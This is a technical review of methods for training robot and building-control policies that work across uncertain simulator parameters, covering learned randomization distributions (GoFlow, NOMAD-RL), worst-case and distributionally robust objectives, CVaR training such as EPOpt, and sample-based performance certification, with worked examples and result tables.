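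Even GoFlow's policies fail in most of the box, because the ranges are extremely wide. The quadruped's body weighs anywhere from 0 to 200 kg, and each of the humanoid's hands weighs up to 30 kg. Curtis and colleagues chose these wide, low-coverage ranges to show what happens when the solvable region is small and off-center. In a separate test on the ant, the other methods lost coverage faster than GoFlow as the ranges grew, so GoFlow's advantage is likely to be smaller on the narrower ranges that engineers normally use.

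Each benchmark uses parameter ranges that suit the method proposed alongside it, which may also explain why DORAEMON did so much worse here than in its own benchmark. DORAEMON's benchmark centered the ranges on each machine's nominal values, so a distribution starting in the middle began with a task the policy could learn. In this benchmark, the middle of the quadruped's mass range is 100 kg.

The shape of the flow can't explain all of GoFlow's results either. The ant and the quadcopter each have only one random parameter, a mass, so the flow has no dependence between parameters to learn. A direct test would be to keep GoFlow's objective and replace the flow with beta or normal distributions, but Curtis and colleagues don't report one.

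A different measure reverses some of the rankings. The same paper gives the average return over the worst 10 percent of outcomes, known as the conditional value at risk or CVaR:

| Method | Cart-pole | Ant | Quadcopter | Quadruped | Humanoid | Gears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed uniform | −920 | 362 | −2.29 | 0.11 | 657 | 8.6 |
| LSDR | −867 | 368 | −1.87 | −0.05 | 533 | 9.3 |
| GoFlow | −821 | 198 | −1.00 | −2.81 | 377 | 14.2 |

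GoFlow is still the best of all six methods on the cart-pole, quadcopter and gears. On the ant, quadruped and humanoid, both uniform sampling and LSDR beat it, sometimes by a wide margin. This is unsurprising, because GoFlow's objective makes environments with low returns rare in training, which saves effort on impossible environments but hurts performance in those that are only difficult. On the quadruped, GoFlow is the better choice for passing in as many environments as possible, but uniform sampling is better if the main concern is the worst failures.

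Curtis and colleagues also tested gear insertion on a real arm. The robot could not see how the gear sat in its gripper and had to find the shaft by touch. In each trial, they shifted the grip at random by up to 1 cm in one direction:

| Method | Successful insertions |
|---|---|
| GoFlow | 9 of 10 |
| Fixed uniform | 6 of 10 |
| ADR, LSDR and DORAEMON | 5 of 10 each |
| No randomization | 3 of 10 |

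This is encouraging, but ten trials per method is a small sample. If the two methods were equally good and succeeded 15 times between them, GoFlow would still lead by at least three about 15 percent of the time. Uniform sampling succeeded six times on the real robot despite a simulated coverage of 0.000. The simulation allowed shifts of up to 5 cm in two directions and a rotation of up to 22.5 degrees, while the real test covered only a small part of that range. A policy can therefore fail across almost all of the simulated range and still work under the conditions that occur.

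The flow sometimes makes training unstable, so GoFlow's results vary more between runs. Increasing β helps but slows learning. The engineer also has to choose α and β, and Curtis and colleagues tuned both separately for each environment.

### A flow over 25 building parameters

*Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (Boitel and Zhang, 2026) applies a similar idea to heating. Its controller, NOMAD-RL, adjusts a thermostat's target temperature and has to work in buildings it was not trained on. The simulator has 25 parameters for the walls, the heat pump and the thermostat's control loop. A neural spline flow represents their joint distribution, which can therefore include correlations such as one between how much sunlight a room receives and how much heat it stores.

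Uniform draws would rarely hit the useful regions in 25 dimensions, so NOMAD-RL improves each draw before using it:

1. Draw candidate buildings uniformly, then move each one by a few gradient steps toward a higher utility. The utility is

   U(ξ) = J(π, ξ) − λ₁ · C(ξ) − λ₂ · log p_φ(ξ)

   where C(ξ) is a penalty for implausible buildings and the last term favors buildings that the flow currently makes rare.
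2. Give each candidate a weight wᵢ proportional to exp(U(ξᵢ)/τ), where a smaller τ concentrates the weight on the best candidates.
3. Fit the flow to the weighted candidates by maximum likelihood, with a penalty on large changes.

The penalty C applies to unrealistic heat-pump efficiencies, equipment that runs at its limit too often, and buildings that an ordinary thermostat can't keep comfortable. ADR, LSDR, DORAEMON and GoFlow have no such term, so they have no way to distinguish unusual machines from impossible ones within their preset ranges.

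Boitel and Zhang measured cost as a combination of electricity, discomfort and equipment strain. Model predictive control (MPC) plans ahead using a model of the building, and in the single-zone test that model was exact:

| NOMAD-RL's cost compared with | Standard building | A different building | Three connected zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed thermostat setting | 70.4% lower | 60.1% lower | 67.9% lower |
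| Same kind of policy, no randomization | 8.7% higher | 51.4% lower | not reported |
| MPC | not reported | 46.6% higher | 14.5% higher |

Randomization slightly reduced performance in the standard building and improved it greatly in the other one. The improvement was measured in only one sampled building, and all of the tests were in simulation. Boitel and Zhang describe the training run as preliminary. They did not compare the flow with uniform or independent distributions, so the gain over the policy trained without randomization may come from randomization in general.

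### Detecting that a robot is outside its trained range

A learned distribution is also a record of where the policy has practiced. Curtis and colleagues use GoFlow's distribution to decide when a robot should act and when it should first gather information. Their planner combines three things: the flow's density p_φ(ξ), a value network V that predicts the policy's return in the environment ξ, and the robot's current belief about ξ. It runs the policy only if

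P( V(s, ξ) > J_T and p_φ(ξ) > ε ) > η

where s is the current state, J_T is the return that counts as success, and the probability is over the robot's belief. The density check is necessary because the value network's predictions are unreliable in environments that training rarely included.

Suppose a policy can insert a gear if the gear's position in the gripper is within 1 cm of the expected position, and the required probability of success, η, is 0.9. If the error in the robot's position estimate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the chance that the gear is within range is only 68 percent, so the robot should look again. If a closer look reduces the standard deviation to 0.4 cm, the chance rises to 99 percent and the robot can proceed.

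In a demonstration with three gears, the robot inserted the largest one immediately but moved its camera closer to the other two before inserting them. The closer view did not reveal how those gears were rotated, but the robot inserted them anyway because the flow had learned that rotation doesn't affect success. An independent range for each parameter could also represent this. The flow has an advantage when the acceptable error in one direction depends on the error in another. The engineer still has to set ε and η by hand for each environment.

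UARL, the method in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, does not need a density. It trains several critics, which are networks that predict the return after a given action. Training makes them accurate on data from the current parameter range and pushes their predictions apart on data from a slightly wider one. Their disagreement then serves as a warning:

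1. Record some motion on the real robot with an existing safe policy.
2. Measure how much the critics disagree about the recorded states and actions.
3. If the disagreement is above a threshold, widen the range of a parameter in simulation, continue training, and measure again.
4. Otherwise, deploy the new policy.

The hardware test used a four-legged robot, ANYmal-D, and ten recorded runs. After training with up to 1 kg added to or removed from the body, the critics' value estimates differed too much to pass the check. They passed after training with up to 3 kg, so training didn't need the simulator's default range of up to 5 kg. The robot then carried a 3 kg load on three kinds of floor for 60 seconds each without failing. The researchers did not run the rejected policy on the robot, so the test doesn't show that the check prevented a failure. In simulation, however, returns in the target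 environment were lower when the critics' estimates differed more.

Unlike the other methods, UARL uses real recordings to decide when to stop widening, but this works only if the recordings are representative of deployment conditions. A recording made on dry floors can't show that the robot will also walk on ice. UARL also widens the range of only one parameter at a time, so it doesn't learn which parameter values occur together.

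### Solvable environments and likely ones

Apart from UARL's check, these methods don't measure how likely an environment is in reality. For example, the robot that must choose one friction setting for surfaces with friction near either 0.2 or 0.8 succeeds if its setting is within 0.15 of the surface's friction. If ADR starts at the average friction, 0.5, the policy learns the setting 0.5 and the interval grows to cover 0.35 to 0.65. The policy succeeds everywhere in that interval, but on only 0.1 percent of real surfaces. Training on an interval from 0.05 to 0.35 would lead to success on half of the real surfaces, but ADR has no basis for preferring that interval because its entropy and simulated success rate are the same.

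Coverage has the same problem. A policy that handles quadruped bodies from 100 to 160 kg covers more of a 0 to 200 kg range than one that handles bodies from 0 to 50 kg, but it is useless for a 30 kg robot.

Unlikely environments can still be useful in training. Gravity in Akkaya and colleagues' simulator ranged from 6 to 14 meters per second squared by the end of ADR training, although gravity on the Earth's surface differs from 9.8 by less than 1 percent. They argue that such variety forces a policy with memory to learn how to adapt. In simulation, the policy turned the cube over about 1.6 seconds faster after practicing within an episode, and it slowed down again when they changed the physical parameters partway through. A small network could predict from the policy's memory alone, with more than 80 percent accuracy, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Such a policy may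 also cope with real effects that the simulator leaves out. But the policy benefits only if it has time to observe and adjust, which the robot with one friction setting does not have.

The preset range and the scale of each parameter also remain assumptions. In GoFlow's cart-pole task, a mass can range from 0.01 to 20 kg. The highest-entropy distribution over that range is uniform and puts 95 percent of its probability above 1 kg. If the simulator used the logarithm of the mass as its parameter instead, the highest-entropy distribution would put only 39 percent there. Maximizing entropy therefore still requires a choice between a uniform and a log-uniform distribution.

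An engineer who does know something about the real parameters can replace the entropy term with a penalty for moving away from a prior p₀(ξ):

maximize over p:  E_{ξ∼p}[ J(π, ξ) ] − α · D_KL(p‖p₀)

With a prior p₀ in the objective, the solution for a fixed policy is proportional to p₀(ξ) · exp(J(π, ξ)/α), and GoFlow's solution is the special case where p₀ is uniform over the box. An environment is then common in training only if it is both plausible and solvable. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* likewise suggests keeping the growing distribution near known values, though it describes this as probably a harder optimization problem. However, the engineer again has to choose the shape of p₀. Even a correct p₀ doesn't make the result match a real fleet, because exp(J/α) still makes the difficult machines rarer in training than in use.

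## Replacing the single distribution with a worst case or a sample-based guarantee

GoFlow and similar methods make difficult environments rarer in training than in deployment. Robust methods instead concentrate on environments where the policy does badly. Some need only a set of possible parameter values, while others still need a complete distribution p(ξ).

### The worst case over a set

Worst-case training uses a set Ξ of possible parameter values and no probabilities:

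maximize over π:  min_{ξ∈Ξ} J(π, ξ)

The robot in the earlier example must choose one setting before it touches a surface. Half of the surfaces have friction near 0.2 and half near 0.8, and Ξ contains all frictions from 0.1 to 0.3 and from 0.7 to 0.9. A setting works only if it is within 0.15 of the true friction, so every fixed setting fails somewhere in Ξ and has a worst-case success rate of zero. By this measure, a setting of 0.2, which works on half of the real surfaces, is no better than 0.5, which works on almost none.

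A robot that flips a coin between 0.2 and 0.8 does better. At every friction in Ξ, exactly one of the two settings works, so the robot succeeds half the time on any surface. Always using 0.2 also succeeds half the time over an even mix of surfaces. But if the engineer expects an even mix and nine surfaces in ten have high friction, always using 0.2 succeeds 10 percent of the time, while flipping the coin still succeeds 50 percent of the time.

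The guarantee depends on Ξ. An engineer who knows only the extremes might choose the whole interval from 0.1 to 0.9, and the coin flip then fails at a friction of 0.5. The best policy for this interval picks 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 with equal probability, which guarantees success one time in three. No policy can guarantee more, because no setting works at more than one of the frictions 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. On the real surfaces this policy succeeds about 33 percent of the time, so including the frictions in the middle lowers the success rate by 17 percentage points.

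Worst-case problems are also hard to solve exactly. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) notes that finding the memoryless policy that performs best in the worse of two fully known environments is already NP-hard. Many methods therefore approximate the problem as a game between two learning programs, a protagonist that controls the robot and an adversary that picks the environment.

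### Leaving out impossible environments

If Ξ includes an environment in which no policy can succeed, the adversary will keep picking it. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a bowl hidden in one of three cabinets, one of which is locked. The robot must decide whether to look for the bowl, and it loses points if the search fails. In the worst case the bowl is in the locked cabinet, so the robot learns never to look, even if in practice the bowl is always in one of the other two.

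Their method, FARR, limits the worst case to feasible environments, which are those where some policy can earn at least λ:

F_λ = { ξ ∈ Ξ : max over π of J(π, ξ) ≥ λ }

Nobody needs to know this set in advance. The game pays the protagonist J(π, ξ) in a feasible environment and a large constant C in an infeasible one, so the adversary loses by picking the latter. Lanier and colleagues prove that if C exceeds every achievable return and at least one environment is feasible, any Nash equilibrium of this game is also an equilibrium of the worst-case game over F_λ alone. (In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.)

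They search for an equilibrium with a version of policy space response oracles:

1. Keep a list of policies and a list of environments, and estimate the payoff for every pair.
2. Solve the resulting table as a game, which gives a probability for each policy and each environment.
3. Train a new policy against the current mixture of environments and add it to the list.
4. Add three random environments. For each one, train a separate policy to find out whether a return of λ is achievable there.
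5. Go back to the first step.

The result is a mixture of policies, and the robot draws one at the start of each episode, much like the coin flip between two settings.

In one test, an agent had to find a hidden goal on a small platform surrounded by lava. It lost 1 point per step for up to 20 steps, and stepping into the lava lost it 15 points and ended the episode. The adversary could also place the goal in the lava, which made the goal infeasible because no policy could earn the required return of −10. Ordinary worst-case training taught the agent to jump into the lava immediately, since searching for an unreachable goal meant losing 20 points. Uniform randomization taught the same behavior because most of the possible goals were in the lava. FARR's agent searched the platform and had the best worst-case return over the feasible goals.

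The other tests used three simulated walking machines, each with three values of λ. The adversary chose the two parameters of a beta distribution, and the simulator drew a horizontal push from it at every time step. FARR did well in all nine settings. Ordinary worst-case training failed in all of them, uniform randomization was competitive in one, and an objective based on regret (the shortfall from the best achievable return) was competitive in two. Because the adversary could choose only beta distributions, the worst case never included a push distribution with two separate peaks inside the range.

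FARR removes impossible environments but not improbable ones. In the friction example, every friction from 0.1 to 0.9 is feasible, because a setting equal to the friction always works. FARR would keep the whole interval and so guarantee only one success in three, although almost no real surface has a friction near 0.5. It also takes a lot of computation, because it trains one policy for every candidate environment. It finds these candidates by random search, which is unlikely to work well with many parameters.

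With FARR, the engineer sets one number, λ, instead of many parameter limits. Lanier and colleagues recommend FARR mainly when the task determines λ, for example as the lowest return an ideal policy would earn in any environment it will meet. If nothing suggests a value and there are only a few parameters, they think setting the limits by hand may be better.

### Ambiguity sets

An engineer usually knows something about probabilities too. Distributionally robust training takes the worst case over an ambiguity set Q of distributions:

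maximize over π:  min_{q∈Q} E_{ξ∼q}[ J(π, ξ) ]

If Q contains only p₀, this is ordinary domain randomization. If Q contains every distribution on Ξ, this is the worst case over Ξ, because the adversary can put all the probability on the worst parameter value.

Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, describe two main ways to build Q. One is to include every distribution with certain moments, such as a given mean and variance. For the two kinds of surface, the set with the correct mean of 0.5 and standard deviation of 0.304 includes both the fitted normal and the true distribution, so the engineer doesn't have to guess the number of peaks. But for any fixed setting, the set also includes a distribution with all its probability on two frictions where that setting fails, so no fixed setting can be guaranteed a success rate above zero. This fits the common criticism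 that such sets are too conservative.

The other way is to include every distribution within some distance ρ of a central distribution p₀. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the distance, the worst case has a convenient form:

min over q with D_KL(q‖p₀) ≤ ρ of E_q[J]  =  max over β > 0 of { −β log E_{p₀}[ exp(−J/β) ] − βρ }

(For large ρ, the maximum may be a limit as β approaches zero.) To see why, fix β and define q_β(ξ) as proportional to p₀(ξ) · exp(−J(π, ξ)/β). Then for any q,

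E_q[J] + β · D_KL(q‖p₀) = β · D_KL(q‖q_β) − β log E_{p₀}[ exp(−J/β) ]

The divergence from q_β is never negative, so the left side is at least the last term. Inside the ball, D_KL(q‖p₀) is at most ρ, which gives the lower bound for each β. The bound is exact at the best β. Estimating the right side of the formula requires only draws from p₀, so an algorithm can do it with ordinary randomized episodes.

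The worst distribution, q_β, makes environments with low returns more likely, while GoFlow's solution with a prior makes them less likely.

Suppose p₀ is the correct even mix of surfaces and ρ is 0.1. The adversary can shift the mix to about 28 percent low friction and 72 percent high. Always using 0.2 then guarantees a success rate of only about 28 percent, while flipping the coin still guarantees 50 percent. Once ρ reaches log 2, about 0.69, the adversary can remove either kind of surface entirely.

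The ball is much less useful if its center has the wrong shape. Let p₀ be the normal distribution fitted to the two kinds of surface. The true distribution has a divergence of about 1.11 from p₀, so the ball needs at least that radius to include it. But at a radius of only 0.48, the adversary can already remove all the frictions at which any given fixed setting works, so every fixed setting has a guarantee of zero. Below 0.48, fixed settings rank the same as under p₀, because each setting either works on a surface or doesn't, and its guarantee therefore depends only on its success rate under p₀. Robust training would still choose 0.5, unless the robot may choose its setting at random.

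### Moving probability to new values

The distributions in a Kullback–Leibler ball around p₀ can change how likely the assumed values are, but they can't add new ones, because D_KL(q‖p₀) is infinite if q gives probability to values that p₀ excludes. Chen and Paschalidis note that this is a particular problem when p₀ consists of measured samples. With measurements from ten robots, every distribution in the ball describes some mix of those ten. Centering the ball on a kernel density estimate avoids this, since the estimate spreads probability around each sample.

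A Wasserstein ball can include distributions that put probability on values outside its center's support, whatever the center is. The Wasserstein distance is the least total effort needed to turn one distribution into another, where effort is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. If the carts' true and assumed friction ranges lie side by side and are each 0.0001 wide, the total variation distance is 1 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.0001. If the return changes by at most L per unit of ξ, the worst average return in a ball of radius ε is at most L · ε below the average under p₀. No finite L exists when success depends on a sharp threshold, as with the friction settings.

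Suppose an engineer assumes that a controller's delay is always 10 milliseconds, but it is 40 milliseconds in a tenth of runs. The Wasserstein distance between the assumed and true distributions is 0.1 × 30 = 3 milliseconds, so a ball of that radius around the assumed distribution includes the true one. But the ball also includes a distribution in which the delay is 310 milliseconds in 1 percent of runs, so the engineer still needs to set an upper limit on the delay. With several parameters, someone must also decide how many milliseconds of delay are equivalent to a kilogram of mass when measuring distance.

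 Derman and Mannor (2020), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, apply Wasserstein balls to MDPs with finitely many states and actions. They assume that each episode has its own transition model, drawn from an unknown distribution. They estimate one model per episode by counting transitions, give each of the n models a weight of 1/n, and take the worst case over all distributions within a radius ε. For any policy π,

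worst-case value ≥ (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ(π) − κ · ε

where vᵢ(π) is the policy's value in the i-th estimated model. The factor κ depends on the policy but is at most βγR_max/(1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest reward and β is a constant. An algorithm can therefore get a robust guarantee from ordinary value calculations, without solving a game. However, if it uses the upper limit for κ, it subtracts the same amount from every policy and chooses the one that is best on average anyway. The penalty is also large. With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and β = 1, it is 9,900 · ε, while no value can exceed 100, so the guarantee is informative only if ε is below about 0.01.

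Derman and Mannor also give a radius at which the guarantee holds for new episodes with a chosen confidence. The radius shrinks as n^(−1/m), where n is the number of recorded transitions and m is the number of states times the number of actions. With ten states and two actions, halving the radius takes about a million times as much data. Basing the radius on the number of transitions also seems too optimistic, since one very long episode would make it tiny but contain only one draw from the distribution of models.

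### Worst cases that change at every step

Much of the theory of robust reinforcement learning uses sets of next-state probabilities instead of distributions over ξ. Each state s and action a has its own set U(s, a), and the value of a policy that takes action a in state s satisfies

v(s) = r(s, a) + γ · min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) v(s′)

The adversary can choose a different member of the set at each step, an assumption called rectangularity. This makes the problem solvable one step at a time, but it allows a cart's mass to change during a task, when a real cart's mass stays the same. Suppose a heavy cart fails the first half of a task 30 percent of the time and a light cart fails the second half 30 percent of the time, with no other failures. Either cart succeeds 70 percent of the time. A rectangular worst case makes the cart heavy in the first half and light in the second, which lowers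 the success rate to 49 percent.

Derman and Mannor use distributions over whole transition models, but they also assume independence between states. In their ball, learning that a cart is heavy in one state gives no information about its mass in another. A ball around p(ξ) keeps the states connected through the cart's shared mass.

### Training on the worst fraction

CVaR at level α, the average return over the worst fraction α of environments, is also a worst case over distributions:

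CVaR_α(π) = min over q with q(ξ) ≤ p₀(ξ)/α of E_{ξ∼q}[ J(π, ξ) ]

To minimize the average return, the adversary raises the density to its limit in the worst environment, then in the next worst, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. These environments have a total probability of α under p₀, so the resulting distribution is p₀ restricted to its worst fraction α. The average return under this distribution is the CVaR, which equals the ordinary average when α = 1 and approaches the worst case over the support of p₀ as α approaches zero.

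Since q is at most p₀/α, its Kullback–Leibler divergence from p₀ is at most log(1/α). Every distribution that CVaR protects against therefore lies in a Kullback–Leibler ball of that radius, and CVaR can't account for values that p₀ excludes either. CVaR may also need a very small α to correct a thin tail. The normal distribution fitted to the controller's delays underestimates the probability of delays of 40 milliseconds or more by a factor of over 70, so α has to be below about 1.4 percent for CVaR to allow for their true frequency.

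Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, train neural network policies this way:

1. Draw 240 parameter vectors from the assumed distribution and run one episode with each.
2. Find the return that separates the worst 10 percent of episodes from the rest.
3. Update the policy using only those 24 episodes, and repeat.

The method first trains on all episodes, because selecting bad ones from the start made learning unstable. It ranks individual episodes, so an episode can also count as bad because of an unlucky start rather than a difficult environment. For the delays above, only about a quarter of 240-episode batches would contain an episode with a delay of 40 milliseconds or more, so selecting the worst episodes can't make up for how rarely long delays are sampled.

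The tests used two simulated machines, Hopper and Half-Cheetah, with independent normal distributions for mass, friction, damping and joint inertia. Hopper's torso mass had a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, with limits at 3 and 9. Policies trained at a single mass often fell over at slightly different masses, while the EPOpt policy worked across the whole range. Rajeswaran and colleagues also varied α and tested the policies on a grid of parameter values:

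| Fraction of episodes used | Mean return | 10th percentile | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 | 2,841 |
| 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 | 3,223 |
| 20% | 3,097 | 1,833 | 3,259 |
| 50% | 3,122 | 1,196 | 1,969 |
| 100% (ordinary randomization) | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,928 |
| Trained at the mean parameters | 1,710 | 414 | 646 |

Training on the worst 10 percent of episodes lowered the mean return by 5 percent and more than doubled the 10th percentile return. The grid probably gave more weight to extreme values than the normal distributions did, so this was a mild test of a wrong distribution. Training on the worst 5 percent instead made even the 10th percentile worse, perhaps because each update then used only 12 episodes.

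A harder test fixed the torso mass at 6 in training and varied the other three parameters. The policy still worked over a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when training also varied the mass. CVaR offers no formal protection at other masses, because the assumed distribution excludes them. The policy may have learned a generally more stable way of hopping.

In the last test, the target's mass and friction were far from the values that the assumed normal distribution made likely. Rajeswaran and colleagues updated the distribution after each episode on the target. They drew parameter vectors ξᵢ from a uniform distribution u, and gave each a weight proportional to

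(likelihood of the recorded episode under ξᵢ) × p₀(ξᵢ)/u(ξᵢ)

They then fitted a new normal distribution to the weighted vectors and trained again. After five episodes the policy hopped without falling, and after 11 it performed well. Learning from scratch on the target took more than 20,000 episodes. But the target was simulated, only two parameters were unknown, and the uniform draws had to cover the true values. Rajeswaran and colleagues warn that this sampling takes a lot of computation when there are more parameters, and suggest trying nonparametric distributions.

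CVaR can also partly correct for a distribution with the wrong shape if the policy can choose its setting at random. Under the normal distribution fitted to the two kinds of surface, with α = 0.5, every fixed setting has a CVaR of zero because it fails on more than half of the assumed surfaces. A policy that chooses among 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 with equal probability has a CVaR of about 24 percent. On the real surfaces it succeeds about a third of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for the fixed setting of 0.5 that ordinary training selects.

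### Letting the user weight the outcomes

You, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *User-Oriented Robust Reinforcement Learning*, replace CVaR's sharp cutoff with weights that decline gradually. They rank environments by the policy's return, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and maximize

E_{ξ∼p}[ J(π, ξ) · W(rank of ξ) ],  with W(x) = (k + 1)(1 − x)^k

The user chooses k. Setting k = 0 gives the ordinary average, and setting k = 21 puts about 90 percent of the weight on the worst 10 percent of environments.

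One version of the algorithm assumes p(ξ) is known. It divides the parameter range into small blocks, tests the policy at one point in each, and weights the results by rank and by the probability of the block. You et al. prove that using an inaccurate p(ξ) causes a loss of at most ε if its total variation distance from the true distribution is at most proportional to ε^d, where d is the number of parameters. With ten parameters, halving ε reduces the permitted distance by a factor of 1,024.

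A simpler argument gives a better bound. For a given policy, the probability of a return below any level changes by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the assumed and true distributions when one replaces the other. No weight exceeds k + 1, so the objective changes by at most (k + 1) · R · TV, where R is the range of returns, and the loss is at most twice that. With k = 0, this is the basic bound for ordinary randomization. With k = 21, it is 22 times as large, because an objective that concentrates on rare environments is more sensitive to errors in their probabilities.

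The other version needs no formula for p(ξ), but during training it needs environments drawn from the true distribution, and a single robot can't supply these. It runs the policy in them, averages the returns in groups and weights the groups by rank. According to the theory, halving the error with d parameters requires 2^(2d+4) times as many episodes, which is 256 times with two parameters and about 17 million times with ten.

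The experiments covered six simulated tasks with two random parameters each. The test environments came from truncated normal distributions, and the results are averages over six training runs:

| Method | Hopper: all / worst 10% | Half-Cheetah: all / worst 10% | Ant: all / worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomization | 1,768 / 442 | 2,428 / 1,895 | 2,272 / 2,163 |
| Normal randomization | 1,993 / 593 | 2,420 / 1,957 | 2,475 / 2,133 |
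| EPOpt | 1,455 / 664 | 2,555 / 2,132 | 2,328 / 2,192 |
| User-oriented, known distribution | 2,007 / 824 | 2,910 / 2,497 | 3,393 / 3,132 |
| User-oriented, unknown distribution | 1,805 / 452 | 2,698 / 2,383 | 3,410 / 3,265 |

Normal randomization used the same distribution family as the test, but it beat uniform randomization in only four of the six tasks on average return and three on the worst 10 percent. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The user-oriented method with a known distribution did best or nearly best on every task. Weighting bad outcomes can't fully explain its advantage, because with k = 0 it has the same objective as ordinary randomization and still scored far higher on Half-Cheetah and Ant. Testing the policy evenly across blocks may have made training more effective.

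### Certifying a policy from sampled environments

A company with access to many real environments can train a policy on any distribution it likes and then check the result. Schnitzer and colleagues divide a sample of environments into a training set and a verification set. They train a policy on the first set and use the second to find a performance level J̃ and a risk ε such that, with confidence 1 − η,

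P( J(π, ξ) < J̃ ) ≤ ε

where ξ is a new environment from the same unknown distribution.

Suppose first that the policy's return in each of N verification environments is known exactly, and let J̃ be the lowest. If more than a fraction ε of all environments had returns below J̃, then all N samples would have missed the worst fraction ε. The chance of that is at most (1 − ε)^N, and setting this equal to η gives

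ε = 1 − η^(1/N)

At 99 percent confidence, the upper bound on the risk is 1.5 percent with 300 environments, 8.8 percent with 50 and 37 percent with ten. With one robot it is 99 percent, which is useless. The bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters or the shape of p(ξ), because the method estimates only how often returns are low, not the density.

In practice, the returns are uncertain too. Schnitzer and colleagues record many runs in each verification environment and compute an interval for every transition probability. The policy's worst value within those intervals is a lower bound on its performance in that environment, with a confidence of 99.99 percent in the experiments. Their main theorem combines this uncertainty with the uncertainty from sampling environments. With 300 verification environments, the risk bound rises from 1.5 to 2.7 percent:

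| Task | Lowest true success rate | Guaranteed success rate | Risk bound | Measured risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flight | 0.711 | 0.710 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.595 | 0.590 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | 0.785 | 0.777 | 2.7% | 0.4% |

The drone task has 15 parameters, far too many for a kernel density estimate from 300 samples. The guarantees are close to the true values, but the experiments used up to a million runs in each environment, which is easy in simulation but impossible on most hardware.

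A user can also ignore the k worst verification environments, which raises the guaranteed performance but also the risk. For the drone, ignoring five raises the risk bound to 5.2 percent, and ignoring ten raises it to 7.5 percent.

The guarantee requires independent samples from the distribution in which the policy will operate, and these samples must not be used in training. Testing on them can show that a policy is bad but doesn't improve it. For example, if an engineer trained the friction robot on the fitted normal distribution and then tested the setting of 0.5 on 300 real surfaces, the robot would fail on nearly all of them.

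### Over-caution and the choice of radius

The usual objection to worst-case methods is that they sacrifice too much performance for events that rarely happen. You et al. argue this using the example of extreme weather in autonomous driving. The size of the loss depends on the task. Caution loses nothing on average in the coin flip between two friction settings, and EPOpt gave up 5 percent on Hopper. Lanier et al. reply that the average can be the wrong goal when safety matters, because a dangerous environment may carry too little weight to affect it.

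When the only uncertainty comes from a limited sample, an engineer can use the data to choose the size of the ambiguity set. Suppose the engineer has measured 100 surfaces and found 50 of each kind. A standard 95 percent confidence region for the mix corresponds to a Kullback–Leibler radius of about 0.019, which allows mixes between 40 and 60 percent. With 10,000 surfaces, the range narrows to between 49 and 51 percent, and the robust policy is nearly the same as the one for the measured mix.

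The engineer can't tell from a sample of past surfaces how different next year's will be, so he or she has to choose the radius for that kind of change by judgment, as users of the other methods choose α, k or λ.

Training for several radii postpones the choice of radius. *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Ajay, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) trains a group of adaptive policies, each robust to a different amount of change in the distribution of tasks, and selects a suitable one at test time. The selection requires some experience with the new tasks, so the method suits a robot that can make several attempts better than one that must succeed on the first.
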